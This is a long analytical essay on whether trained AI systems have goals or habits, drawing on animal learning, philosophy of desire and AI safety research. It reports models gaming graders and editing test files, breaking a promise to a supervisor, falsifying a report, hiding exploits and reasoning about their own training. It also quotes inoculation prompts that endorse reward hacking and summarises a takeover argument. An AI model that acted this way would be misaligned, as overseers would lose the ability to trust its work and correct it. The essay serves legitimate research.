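A rat in a box learns to press a lever for food pellets. It may press because it expects a pellet and wants one, or the pellets may only have strengthened a tendency to press whenever the rat is in the box. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes how psychologists tell these two possibilities apart.

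Once the rat has learned to press, the experimenter takes away the lever, gives the rat some pellets, and makes it sick with an injection of lithium chloride. The rat comes to dislike the pellets. Other rats get the same pellets and injections on separate days, so they don't connect the two. Then every rat gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer produces anything.

Withholding the pellets in the last step matters because a rat that still got them could learn at the lever that pressing now brings something disgusting, and would then press less even if it had been pressing out of habit. Without pellets, a rat can only combine two things it learned separately, that the lever produces pellets and that pellets are disgusting.

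Rats often press much less after this treatment, and psychologists call their pressing goal-directed. After long training, pressing becomes a habit for many rats, and they press as often as rats that still like pellets, even though they would refuse a pellet. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports a gentler version of the test, in which mice could fill up for 45 minutes on either the flavoured drink they had been working for or a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed the lever less after filling up on the drink they had earned.

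The number of times an animal is rewarded doesn't settle whether its behaviour becomes a habit or stays goal-directed. In some experiments, about 360 rewarded lever presses are enough to form a habit. Bouton and his colleagues trained rats to press only while a 30-second tone sounded, and the behaviour was still goal-directed after about 1,054 rewarded presses. In that experiment, only about half of the tones brought a pellet. When rats could earn a pellet during every tone, they did form a habit. Bouton suggests that animals stop paying attention to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable. He also cites evidence that a change of surroundings can make a habit goal-directed again, so the rat hasn't forgotten that pressing the lever brings food.

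### A version for networks

Suppose reinforcement learning has rewarded a model for making a program pass its tests, and the model now edits code until the tests pass. To copy the rat experiment, researchers would stop training, so that the parameters can't change, and then tell the model that the user has thrown the tests away and wants an explanation of the code instead. If the model keeps editing until the tests pass, it is behaving like a rat with a habit. If it stops and writes the explanation, its editing depended on what it expected the editing to achieve.

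A model might also keep editing because it wants passing tests for their own sake, in which case learning about the user's wishes wouldn't make it want them less. Researchers could distinguish this desire from a habit by disabling the editing tool and leaving another way to make the tests pass. A model with only a habit would keep calling the disabled tool, while one that wanted passing tests would look for the other way. A model that wanted them might still fail to find it because it lacked the ability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore tests ability first, then changes the layout of a grid without making the task harder or easier.

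Psychologists can make food itself unattractive to a rat, and researchers may be able to do something similar inside a network. Williams describes an experiment by Gilg and colleagues, who found a pattern of activity in a language model that tracked how strongly it preferred one task to another. Strengthening the pattern for a task could make the model choose that task over one it would normally have picked. But removing the pattern hardly changed the model's ordinary choices, and the same intervention had no effect in a larger model. The pattern is therefore at most part of what produces the choices.

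### Desire as part of a learning system

Timothy Schroeder, developing an idea of Fred Dretske's, defines desire by its effect on learning. On this theory, wanting something for its own sake means that representing it drives reward-based learning. A father wants his daughter to be happy if finding out that she is happy acts as a reward in his brain, strengthening whatever led to it. According to a review of *In Praise of Desire*, Schroeder's later book with Nomy Arpaly, neither a push to act nor a feeling of pleasure is essential to desire.

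Schroeder's evidence comes from neuroscience. He argues that the brain's dopamine system, which drives this kind of learning, is also a shared cause of the actions and pleasures we associate with desire. His theory also explains why a tired father may do less for his daughter without wanting her happiness any less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes as a drawback that, on this theory, a creature could want sunny days without being able to move or feel anything, so long as it could represent sunny days and learn in the right way.

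The model that learned to make tests pass got its reward from a separate grading program, so training could change its parameters without the network representing passing tests as a reward. On Schroeder's theory, we therefore have no reason to say that the network itself wanted the tests to pass, however hard it worked at them. We could perhaps ascribe the desire to the network and the grader together, but the two stop working together when training ends.

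A released model could still have desires on this theory if it learned from an internal reward during a conversation. Williams discusses a possible candidate for such a reward. Han and colleagues trained a small language model to move through a maze described in text, where some squares earned a reward and others a penalty. They found a pattern of activity in the model that tracked success and failure in the maze and on mathematics problems. But the reward used in training was external and changed the parameters directly, and Williams finds no evidence that the model learned anything from the internal pattern.

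To check this, he proposes that researchers let a model that has never seen the maze explore it with its parameters fixed. After each move, they would push its activity towards the "success" end of the pattern for good squares and towards the "failure" end for bad ones, and give it no other feedback. If the model came to seek out the good squares, and kept doing so after the researchers stopped intervening, the pattern would be working as a reward. On Schroeder's theory, this would be some evidence that a model can want things after training.

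Without such evidence, the theory implies, surprisingly, that released models have no desires. If a drug stopped a father from learning from rewards for an afternoon and his daughter cried, he would presumably still go to comfort her, and we would say that he wanted to. Schroeder could reply that the father's reward system still exists and is only blocked, while the released network may never have had one. That difference is real, but it doesn't help us predict what the network will do. Under a theory based on action, a network that keeps finding new ways to make tests pass wants them to pass.

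### Why reinforcement learning might give a system goals

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, looks at how a system learned in the past instead of whether it is still learning. He starts from Dretske's account of action, which has three conditions:

- the system has an internal state that goes along with some feature of its surroundings
- the system learns to produce a certain behaviour when it is in that state
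- it learns this partly because the state goes along with the feature.

A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets all three. Some state of its visual system occurs when red pellets are in view, and the bird learns to peck when in that state because doing so gets it something tasty.

Butlin thinks these conditions are too weak, because AlexNet, a network that learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, also meets them. It has internal patterns that tend to occur when it is shown a panda, and it learned to answer "panda" when they occur. But it doesn't seem to pursue anything, and it has a function without being an agent, as a heart does.

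AlexNet learned by supervised learning, in which the training procedure compares each output with the correct one. Its answer to one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next. In reinforcement learning, the system gets a reward without being told the correct output, and its outputs affect what it encounters next. To do well, it may have to choose an output that brings no immediate reward but makes a later one possible. Butlin calls this sensitivity to the instrumental value of outputs, and he thinks it is what gives a system goals.

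### How credit passes back along a chain

Temporal-difference learning shows how a system can acquire this sensitivity. Butlin's example is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the changes in the score. For each action *a* in each situation *s*, the program estimates Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect to follow. After each action, it computes an error:

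error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

R is the immediate reward, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The program then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new one.

Suppose a player in a game climbs some stairs, takes a key and opens a chest, and only opening the chest earns points, 10 of them. Let γ be 0.9, let every estimate start at zero, and let each update correct half of the error. On the first run, the estimate for opening the chest rises to 5, while the estimates for the stairs and the key stay at zero. On the second run, taking the key leads to a situation with an estimated value of 5, so the error is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the estimate for the key rises to 2.25. The estimate for the stairs rises above zero only on the third run.

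| Completed runs | Climb the stairs | Take the key | Open the chest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 2.53 | 6.19 | 9.38 |

After many runs, the estimates approach 8.1, 9 and 10. Suppose the player could instead pick up a coin at the foot of the stairs, which earns 1 point and ends the game. From the third run on, the program gives the stairs a higher value than the coin, although climbing them earns no points in itself.

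Butlin's distinction between functions and goals follows from this. On Butlin's theory, as on Shea's, training can give functions to the parts of any network. A goal belongs to a whole system, because the whole system acts, is affected by the consequences and acts again. We can explain why the program climbs the stairs by saying that this contributes to a higher score over the game, but we can't explain any of AlexNet's answers this way.

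But the program would fail a devaluation test. Suppose we stop it learning and change the chest so that the program loses 10 points for opening it. Its estimate for the stairs is still high, so it climbs them. A model-based program instead stores where each action leads and how rewarding each situation is, and uses this to look ahead before choosing. If we changed its record of the chest, it would take the coin without any further learning. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes research that models habits and goal-directed behaviour in the brain in much the same way.

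Butlin counts both programs as having goals, and says he isn't trying to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit. A goal in his sense is therefore closer to an ultimate end of the whole system than to a proximate end. It explains why the system came to act as it does, but the system doesn't have to represent the goal when it acts.

### Frozen systems, mimics and pretrained models

Butlin thinks a frozen system, one that no longer learns, is still an agent because its outputs still result from learning that was sensitive to their instrumental value. It wasn't an agent before training, and became one gradually as learning came to explain more of what it did. Schroeder's theory makes desire depend on a working connection to learning, so the two accounts can conflict about the same released model.

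Supervised learning can copy an agent's behaviour. Suppose we record what the trained game-player does in every situation and train a second network to reproduce it. The copy also climbs the stairs, takes the key and opens the chest. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent. The chest explains why the original climbs the stairs, but the copy's training only compared its moves with the recorded ones. If someone had emptied the chest while the copy was training on the old records, the copy would still have learned the same moves.

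A perfect copy would play exactly like the original, so we can't use Butlin's distinction alone to predict that one will be more flexible or more dangerous than the other.

Pretrained language models aren't agents on Butlin's account either. During pretraining, the model's prediction of the next word doesn't affect what text it sees next. When people later use the model to write, each word it produces becomes part of its input, but it never learned to take advantage of this. Even if it looks several words ahead to predict the next one better, it isn't choosing that word for what it makes possible later. Butlin allows that such a model could be a large step towards an agent. If it could predict how a user would reply to each possible remark, it would only need a way to evaluate the resulting conversations and choose between them.

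### Models trained on long tasks

Reinforcement learning on long tasks supplies most of what Butlin found missing. Suppose a model has to repair a program. It runs the program to reproduce the fault, and the error message becomes part of its next input. It uses the message to find the faulty line, changes it, and runs the tests. Reproducing the fault brought no reward itself, but it made the repair possible. If training rewards whole attempts that succeed, it strengthens steps like this because they lead to success.

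Besides temporal-difference learning, Butlin accepts a simpler method, Monte Carlo control, which records the total reward that followed each action and averages it over many attempts. Training that gives every step in a successful attempt the same credit is similar, so by his criterion, a model trained this way has goals and keeps them after its parameters stop changing.

It is less clear whether reinforcement learning on single answers meets Butlin's criterion for agency. Butlin doesn't count a program as an agent if it only learns which of several slot machines pays best, because its choices don't change the situation it faces next. If we treat a chatbot's whole answer as one output, rewarding single answers is like the slot machine case. If we treat each word as an output, each one changes the input for the next, and the criterion may be met. Long tasks avoid this problem because the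 model's actions change the files and error messages it works with next.

The criterion also doesn't apply equally to everything a model does. Reinforcement learning may explain why it reproduces a bug before trying to fix it, while pretraining explains why it writes "Let me take a look" first. On Butlin's account, the model's goal is greater reward over the episode, whether or not it thinks about reward when it runs the tests.

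### Do language models have beliefs and desires?

Goldstein and Levinstein consider two ways of deciding whether a language model wants anything. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its complex behaviour. Representationalists also require internal states that represent things in the world and affect the system's behaviour in the right way. Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models have internal representations, such as Othello-GPT's record of the board. They are less sure about desires, because these also require stable dispositions to act.

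The best evidence for desires comes from models that carry out long tasks. A coding agent divides a job into parts, writes the code, runs tests and tries something else when its plan fails. A natural explanation is that it believes a certain file has a fault and wants to give the user a working program. The agent also chooses its means flexibly, which distinguishes its behavior from mere habit.

Goldstein and Levinstein mention as complications that users set an agent's goals and that many agents begin each session with no memory of the last. Neither seems to rule out desires. An accountant can want to finish a tax return that a client gave her, and someone with severe amnesia can want a glass of water. A more serious worry, which they take from the philosopher Raphaël Millière, is that training produces shallow tendencies that depend heavily on the prompt. The agent's behaviour might then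 come from several narrower aims with no clear order of priority.

Instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have desires. A small change in the wording of a question can make a model behave very differently, and it is hard to believe that a system has an aim if rephrasing a sentence makes it drop that aim. One possible answer is that each conversation produces a separate agent. An agent playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry, even if an agent in another conversation wants to write a good poem. These desires would be short-lived, but they can still explain what happens within a conversation.

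Even within one session, a model may not have a single stable goal. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) switched agents between goals in simulations, the longest of which ran to more than 140,000 words or word-pieces, and asked them at the end to state their goals. The longer the agents had spent on an intermediate goal, the further their stated goals moved from the original one, often to a mixture of the two. These were older models, and newer ones may drift less. Gilg and colleagues' work also suggests that a model's preferences can change with the character it is playing, so some apparent desires may belong to the character more than to the model.

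The other answer is that the behaviour only looks unstable, because the model has one lasting goal, such as pleasing the user, and different users want different things. This is possible, but such a goal is easy to fit to almost any helpful answer after the fact. A devaluation test would be more informative. Suppose a model usually agrees with its users, and one of them mentions that she can't stand people who agree with everything she says. If the model's goal is to please her, it should start to disagree when it has reason to. If it still agrees with everything she says, it probably just has a habit of agreeing.

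## Do trained models pursue the training signal itself?

A chatbot that agrees with everyone could be pursuing the reward that agreement brought during training, rather than trying to please its users. Animals seldom pursue fitness itself, but reward is only a rough counterpart of fitness. Researchers can test whether a trained network pursues reward.

### Running past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ended the level and earned a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the enemies skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and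 ran on to the end of the level.

An agent running to the right will sometimes hit a coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earned reward by opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys, including ones it had no use for, before opening the remaining chests. Langosco and colleagues compare such agents to humans, who care more about food or love than about the number of their descendants.

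More varied training largely corrected the CoinRun agent's behaviour. Placing the coin randomly in only 2 per cent of the training levels improved it greatly. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent whose training coins could be anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later found coins anywhere in the level.

These agents saw only a game's pixels, which held no information about their training. They could pursue coins, keys or the right-hand side of a level, but they could hardly pursue reward itself. A language model is trained on text that discusses reward and grading, so it could pursue reward or high grades directly.

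### Acting on beliefs about the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied whether language models do this. The study was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that the model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a program that scores the model in training, or a test or monitor that checks its behaviour later. The CoinRun agent wasn't reward-seeking in this sense, even though it earned reward.

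The researchers worked mainly with checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. The checkpoints came from a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's abilities, without safety training. In one test, a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered "4".

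Such examples are suggestive, but a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt isn't a reliable test either, because the model may suspect it is being tested. In one case, a model decided to follow the user's preference over the grader's because it thought the graders would really reward that, so judging by its answer alone would have made it seem loyal to the user.

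### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues therefore taught the model a false claim before testing it. They fine-tuned it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, written as though the claim were true. The model learned the claim much as it had learned other facts in pretraining, so the test prompt didn't have to mention it.

For example, one copy of a model was trained on documents in which OpenAI's automatic grader gives higher scores to Python code with list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list, while OpenAI's leadership wants ordinary loops. A second copy was trained on documents with these preferences swapped. About 4,600 documents covered each side. They described only the preferences, not how any AI model had behaved, because the model being trained might simply have imitated that behaviour.

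Both copies then wrote code for the same tasks, and the researchers calculated

gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and leadership wants loops − rate when leadership wants them and the grader wants loops.

If a model uses comprehensions 90 per cent of the time in the first case and 20 per cent in the second, the gap is 70 points in the grader's favour. The gap is negative if the model does what leadership wants, and about zero if it ignores both.

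The researchers needed two parties with opposite wishes because a model's beliefs about what one party wants can affect its beliefs about what another wants. In an early experiment, they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which European law required comprehensions. The model concluded that leadership must endorse the law, and started writing comprehensions. A model that learns only what the grader wants might likewise assume that users want it.

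In ordinary testing, a model whose goal is to do what its developers intend usually behaves the same as one whose goal is a high score, because graders mostly reward what developers intend. Researchers use the invented documents to tell the two goals apart. The method resembles the devaluation test for rats, except that the researchers change the model's beliefs about what will earn approval instead of making approval less attractive.

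To check the method, the researchers trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps favoured the intended party for all three. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model already leaned that way, and the researchers think their training had not fully overcome this.

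### A promise to a supervisor

They then applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, using style choices such as comprehensions and quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during reinforcement learning. When the documents set users against leadership, or either against European law, the gaps changed much less. This is good evidence that later checkpoints hadn't simply become better at absorbing documents, because that should have widened every gap. The growth was clear on some sets of tasks and doubtful on others.

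The most striking results concern honesty. A model has to complete a programming task, which requires a restricted tool. To get the necessary permissions, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. One copy had read that the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty, and the other had read the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
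|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each rate comes from about 300 attempts. The late checkpoint broke its promise at about the 87 per cent rate in the table even before it read any of the documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. It became honest when it learned from documents that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents said that leadership wanted the task finished.

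For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents cut promise-breaking well below its original rate. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest regardless of what the grader would reward. This is one reason to compare the gaps between the two sets rather than the separate rates. In a second test, where a model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a regulatory report, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

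Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Both had learned to cheat by editing the files that tested their code. This training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

These averages cover only one choice of style, between comprehensions and loops, on short Python tasks. The gaps mostly grew on other tasks too, though not consistently for Kimi K2.5, perhaps because documents describing OpenAI were less relevant to it. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the cheating models seem to have learned something broader than a single trick.

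The evidence of an increase during ordinary training comes from one run of one model, and we can't infer from it how often the released version of o3 would behave this way. Most of the tasks were also short. If the method found no gap in another model, the documents might just not have affected that model enough.

### Approval for its own sake?

The study cannot show that reward is a terminal end for any of these models. Højmark and colleagues state that their definition doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants approval to protect some other goal. For example, a model might want to keep its present aims and expect training to change them if it scores badly. Like a model that simply liked high scores, it would break the promise because it believed the grader would reward this.

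To separate these motives, researchers would have to change a different belief. They could write documents saying that a certain grader's scores are discarded and never affect the model. A model that wanted approval only to avoid being changed would have no reason to satisfy that grader, while one that wanted approval for its own sake might still try. The test could still mislead if the model didn't count a discarded score as real approval.

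It's also unclear exactly what a reward-seeking model pursues. Its target could be meeting the grader's criteria, whatever will change its parameters, or a number stored in a particular place in a computer's memory. All of these can lead the model to write the same code while the grader is working normally.

Evidence from models' internal activity suggests that awareness of a grader often has modest effects. Højmark and colleagues cite a report in which Anthropic found signs of such awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, weakening the internal pattern representing a grader lowered the model's reward in training. But a reader of the study's forum version, *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, quoted Anthropic's assessment that the awareness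 was usually a "passive belief that the model will be graded". Suppressing it mainly changed style and presentation, and didn't make the model behave much worse.

### Could varied training favour reward-seeking?

The behavioural selection model predicts that motivations leading to high reward will gain influence, but a model can also earn high reward by learning a separate trick for each task. *Physics of RL*, an essay published in March 2026, uses a simple mathematical model to ask when reward-seeking would win. On any one kind of task,

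average reward = p × s + (1 − p) × l,

where p is the share of attempts in which the model reasons about reward, s is the average reward of those attempts, and l is the average reward of the rest. Reinforcement learning raises p if s is greater than l. It also raises s and l themselves, each of them faster the more often the model uses that approach.

Whether reward-seeking becomes common therefore depends on whether it spreads before the model learns to do as well without it. Suppose a model reasons about reward in only one attempt in a thousand, but earns 0.8 on average when it does and 0.4 when it doesn't. Reward-seeking starts to spread because it earns more. Meanwhile, the model gets 999 times as much practice at solving the task without it. If those other attempts also reach an average of 0.8 while reward-seeking is still rare, it loses its advantage and stays rare.

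Adding more kinds of task can change the result, because practice at reward-seeking may carry over between them while narrow tricks do not. For example, if there are 100 kinds of task, and practice at reward-seeking on one kind helps a tenth as much on each of the other 99, then reward-seeking improves 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 times as fast as it would with a single kind. The narrow tricks improve no faster.

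In the essay's simulations, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more kinds of task it needed to win. Making it ten times rarer multiplied the number of kinds needed by roughly the same factor each time, so the relationship was close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

The essay calls these "toy" scaling laws, and they depend heavily on its assumptions. It assumes that reasoning about reward gives the model an advantage on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as other skills do. It also assumes, probably wrongly, that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help the model when it does think about reward. One reader pointed out that arithmetic is useful on many tasks too, so a general skill needn't have anything to do with reward. Another wanted the scaling laws to include how hard each skill is to acquire, since one general skill might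 be easier to acquire than many narrow ones. A narrower motivation might also bring better strategies to mind than a general wish for reward.

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* also describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it happens to try first. Training on text or examples before reinforcement learning could therefore affect whether reward-seeking develops.

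If the essay is right, more varied training makes an agent less likely to pursue a proxy such as the right-hand side of a CoinRun level, but more likely to pursue reward itself. Moving the coin taught the CoinRun agent to pursue coins instead of the right-hand side, because the two no longer went together. But the coin still brought the reward in every level, so no rearrangement of the levels could separate wanting coins from wanting reward. A wider range of games would make reward the only thing they all had in common. Højmark and colleagues similarly doubt that more varied training will remove reward-seeking, because an agent that correctly predicts its grader never loses reward for doing so.

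### This episode or all of them?

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that the usual reward-seeker wants a high reward on its current episode. But a model could also want high rewards in later episodes, or for every copy with the same parameters, which would make it more dangerous. A model that cares only about the current episode has no reason to hide its motives so that developers will release it. A model with broader aims might conceal a way of cheating so that other copies could keep using it.

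Suppose two copies of a model work on the same program, and each gets a reward for its own part. One copy gives up 0.2 of its reward to help the other, which gains 0.5. If they were animals with identical genes, Hamilton's rule would predict that selection favours helping, because their relatedness is 1 and 0.5 is greater than 0.2. But reinforcement learning gives the helper less credit for an attempt that included helping, and gives the other copy more credit for whatever it was doing itself, so the disposition to help gets weaker.

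This pressure exists only if episodes affect one another. If they don't, a desire for reward in other episodes rarely changes what a model does, so training may not remove it. Pretraining might even encourage this desire, since people usually refer to all of a model's copies by one name, as though they were one individual. The two motives are also so similar that a small change in what a model counts as "itself" might turn one into the other.

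A model that cares about later episodes may also learn to hide this. For example, developers might train a model to confess, in a separate episode, any cheating in an earlier one. If the model lies to protect a useful exploit, it loses the reward for confessing. Training could make the model stop caring about later episodes, or teach it to confess now and wait for a better opportunity. The second result requires the model to understand how training changes it.

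### Knowing about one's own training

People discovered natural selection long after it had shaped their desires, and learning about it does not change their genes. A language model, however, can use its knowledge of reinforcement learning while training is still changing its parameters.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines how this knowledge appeared in o3's reasoning during the same stage of training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario it has been given. On tests of good conduct, the share of attempts in which o3 said it was in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although it hadn't been trained on tests of this kind. Metagaming also became more common on ordinary tests of ability.

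Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. In the test with falsified reports, the model wrote about as much as before, but more of its attempts mentioned oversight. The increase also depended on the consequences of the score. When researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that a high score would prevent its release, it talked about evaluation more as training progressed. There was no such increase in another version of the test, where a low score would prevent release.

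The model sometimes recognised that it was being tested but guessed wrongly which answer would pass. It also used words such as "training" and "evaluation" interchangeably, so the researchers often couldn't tell which situation it thought it was in. They say that metagaming may be hard to classify as terminal or instrumental.

Later training didn't reliably remove it. On an impossible programming task, the rate fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent by the time OpenAI released o3. In the test with falsified reports, it fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent, and misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had become honest for good reasons or had learned to consider its graders without writing about them.

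A model that understands training could try to influence what training does to it, which no animal could have done while its own desires were evolving. An October 2026 paper from Apollo Research reports that the language model GLM-5.3 sometimes considers how its actions during training will shape its future behaviour.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

Developers can also use instructions to reduce how much bad behaviour a model learns from its training data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) added a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts, then left it out when they used the model. For example, if the training answers cheated on programming tests, the prompt might tell the model to "hard-code the solution to pass the tests", as they put it in a summary of their work. In four settings, the model learned less of the bad behaviour, without much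 loss of useful skills.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) published the same idea at the same time, in a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a model on answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English when the instruction was removed.

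The mathematics of training suggests why. Suppose a model would answer in Spanish 1 per cent of the time without the instruction and 95 per cent of the time with it. If we treat the choice of language as a single decision, training pushes up the score for Spanish in proportion to one minus the probability of Spanish. That factor is 0.99 without the instruction and 0.05 with it, so training has much less to change when the instruction is present. Wichers and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the prompts that brought out the bad behaviour most strongly before training also gave the best protection.

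Similar instructions can affect what a model learns from reward. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers trained two small language models by reinforcement learning with a prompt that encouraged them to exploit a loophole. The models exploited it almost every time during training, but almost never after the researchers removed that part of the prompt. A prompt in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) goes further and asks a model to exploit any loophole it finds so that its developers can improve their tests. The prompt includes this sentence: "Reward hacking is considered helpful, aligned behavior in this case."

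Two training runs can therefore reward cheating equally and still produce different dispositions. In both, cheating became more common because it earned reward, so it has the same ultimate end. But one model may learn to cheat in general, while the other learns to cheat when asked. Similarly, a boxer who earns money by hitting people in the ring doesn't usually hit strangers in the street. Natural selection can't attach this kind of explanation to the behaviour it favours.

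Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026). But the same paper cites evidence that inoculation prompting protects only partly against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. Instilling a belief doesn't seem to work as well as giving an instruction. *Shallow Beliefs* found that fine-tuning on synthetic documents did not prevent reward hacking from making a model misbehave more widely. Højmark and colleagues' study used the same technique, so its results call for some caution, although its documents clearly changed the models' behavior.

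The bad behaviour may also remain in the model. Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code with a prompt calling it a "malicious, evil assistant". The model seldom gave malicious answers under ordinary conditions, but it gave them readily when later prompted with "You are evil", and to some extent when prompted only with "You write insecure code". *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that harmless-looking prompts could also bring out bad behaviour in models trained this way.

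So the model may have tied everything it learned to the wording of the training prompt, rather than understanding that its developers approved of the behaviour only in training. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* found that good traits can also disappear when the prompt is removed. Varying the wording during training brought back the good traits, but also more of the bad ones. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* describes a finding that sentences resembling the training prompt can trigger bad behaviour even when they mean the opposite, which we wouldn't expect if the model understood why its developers approved of the behaviour in training.

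## Which biological conclusions about ends carry over to trained networks?

Adding an instruction to the training prompts can change what a model learns from a reward, so knowing what training rewarded isn't enough to predict how the model will behave later. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that this kind of unpredictability will be fatal. They expect a superhuman AI system built with anything like current methods to want things nobody trained it to want, and to kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Their argument relies heavily on a comparison with human evolution.

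### From contraception to AI

The part of their argument that concerns ends runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection favoured our ancestors' genes for one kind of effect, which was leaving more descendants.
2. The result was people who desire other things, such as sweet food and sex, that usually led to descendants.
3. People now have more options and can satisfy these desires without having descendants, for instance by using contraception.
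4. Training resembles selection because it strengthens whatever produces good outward behaviour, regardless of the motive behind it.
5. A trained AI system will therefore probably want things that merely accompanied good behaviour in training.
6. A much more capable system will have options it never had in training, and some of them will satisfy its desires better than doing what its developers intended.
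7. Developers won't find and correct all such desires in time.
8. So a powerful AI system will pursue things that its developers never intended.

AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives an example of the sixth step. An AI system that learned to win people's approval might discover that it could make them express happiness by drugging them. To get from the eighth step to human extinction, Yudkowsky and Soares need further premises, such as that the system would win a conflict with humanity.

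*If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a review of the book, paraphrases the conclusion as the claim that a mind's training "tells you little about what it will want" in other circumstances. Yudkowsky and Soares also make a stronger claim, that an AI system's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Unpredictability alone doesn't make a bad result nearly certain, so the stronger claim also depends on their premises that only a tiny share of the things an AI system could want would be good for people, and that training won't reliably find that share.

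The differences between training and natural selection affect different premises:

| Difference | Premise | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Networks don't reproduce in ordinary training | 4 | Very little, since training can strengthen a disposition without copying it |
| Training changes the network itself, as experience changes a brain | 4 | Selection on genes may be the wrong comparison |
| Engineers write down the objective | 1 | Selection may have had no constant target for people to abandon |
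| A network follows a single path | 5 | The order of training can affect which desires develop |
| Every parameter gets its own correction | 5 | Training can correct a bad disposition more precisely, if it triggers and scores it |
| A language model can know about its training | 5 | The intended aim is available for the model to adopt |
| Developers test and retrain models | 7 | They can remove some bad dispositions before release |

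Some defenders of the argument accept the differences but doubt that they matter. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, a pessimist called Doomimir says he brings up human evolution because it is our only example of an outer optimisation process producing general intelligence. This is a reason to study the example, but one case can't show how often the same thing would happen under a different process.

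### What follows from a small genome?

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss gradient descent in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of their book's online supplement. The human genome holds at most about 750 megabytes, less than a thousandth of the storage needed for the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 language model.

They think the small genome helps to explain why people can be real friends. Our ancestors did better if others saw them as good friends, and a simple way for genes to achieve this was to make people really care about their friends. Instructions covering every case where betrayal would be advantageous wouldn't have fitted into a few genes. People also had to look honest before they were clever enough to know when lying was safe. A network trained by gradient descent has room for huge numbers of separate conversational patterns, so it can produce friendly conversation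 without friendship. They compare this to predicting what drunk people will say, which doesn't require being drunk.

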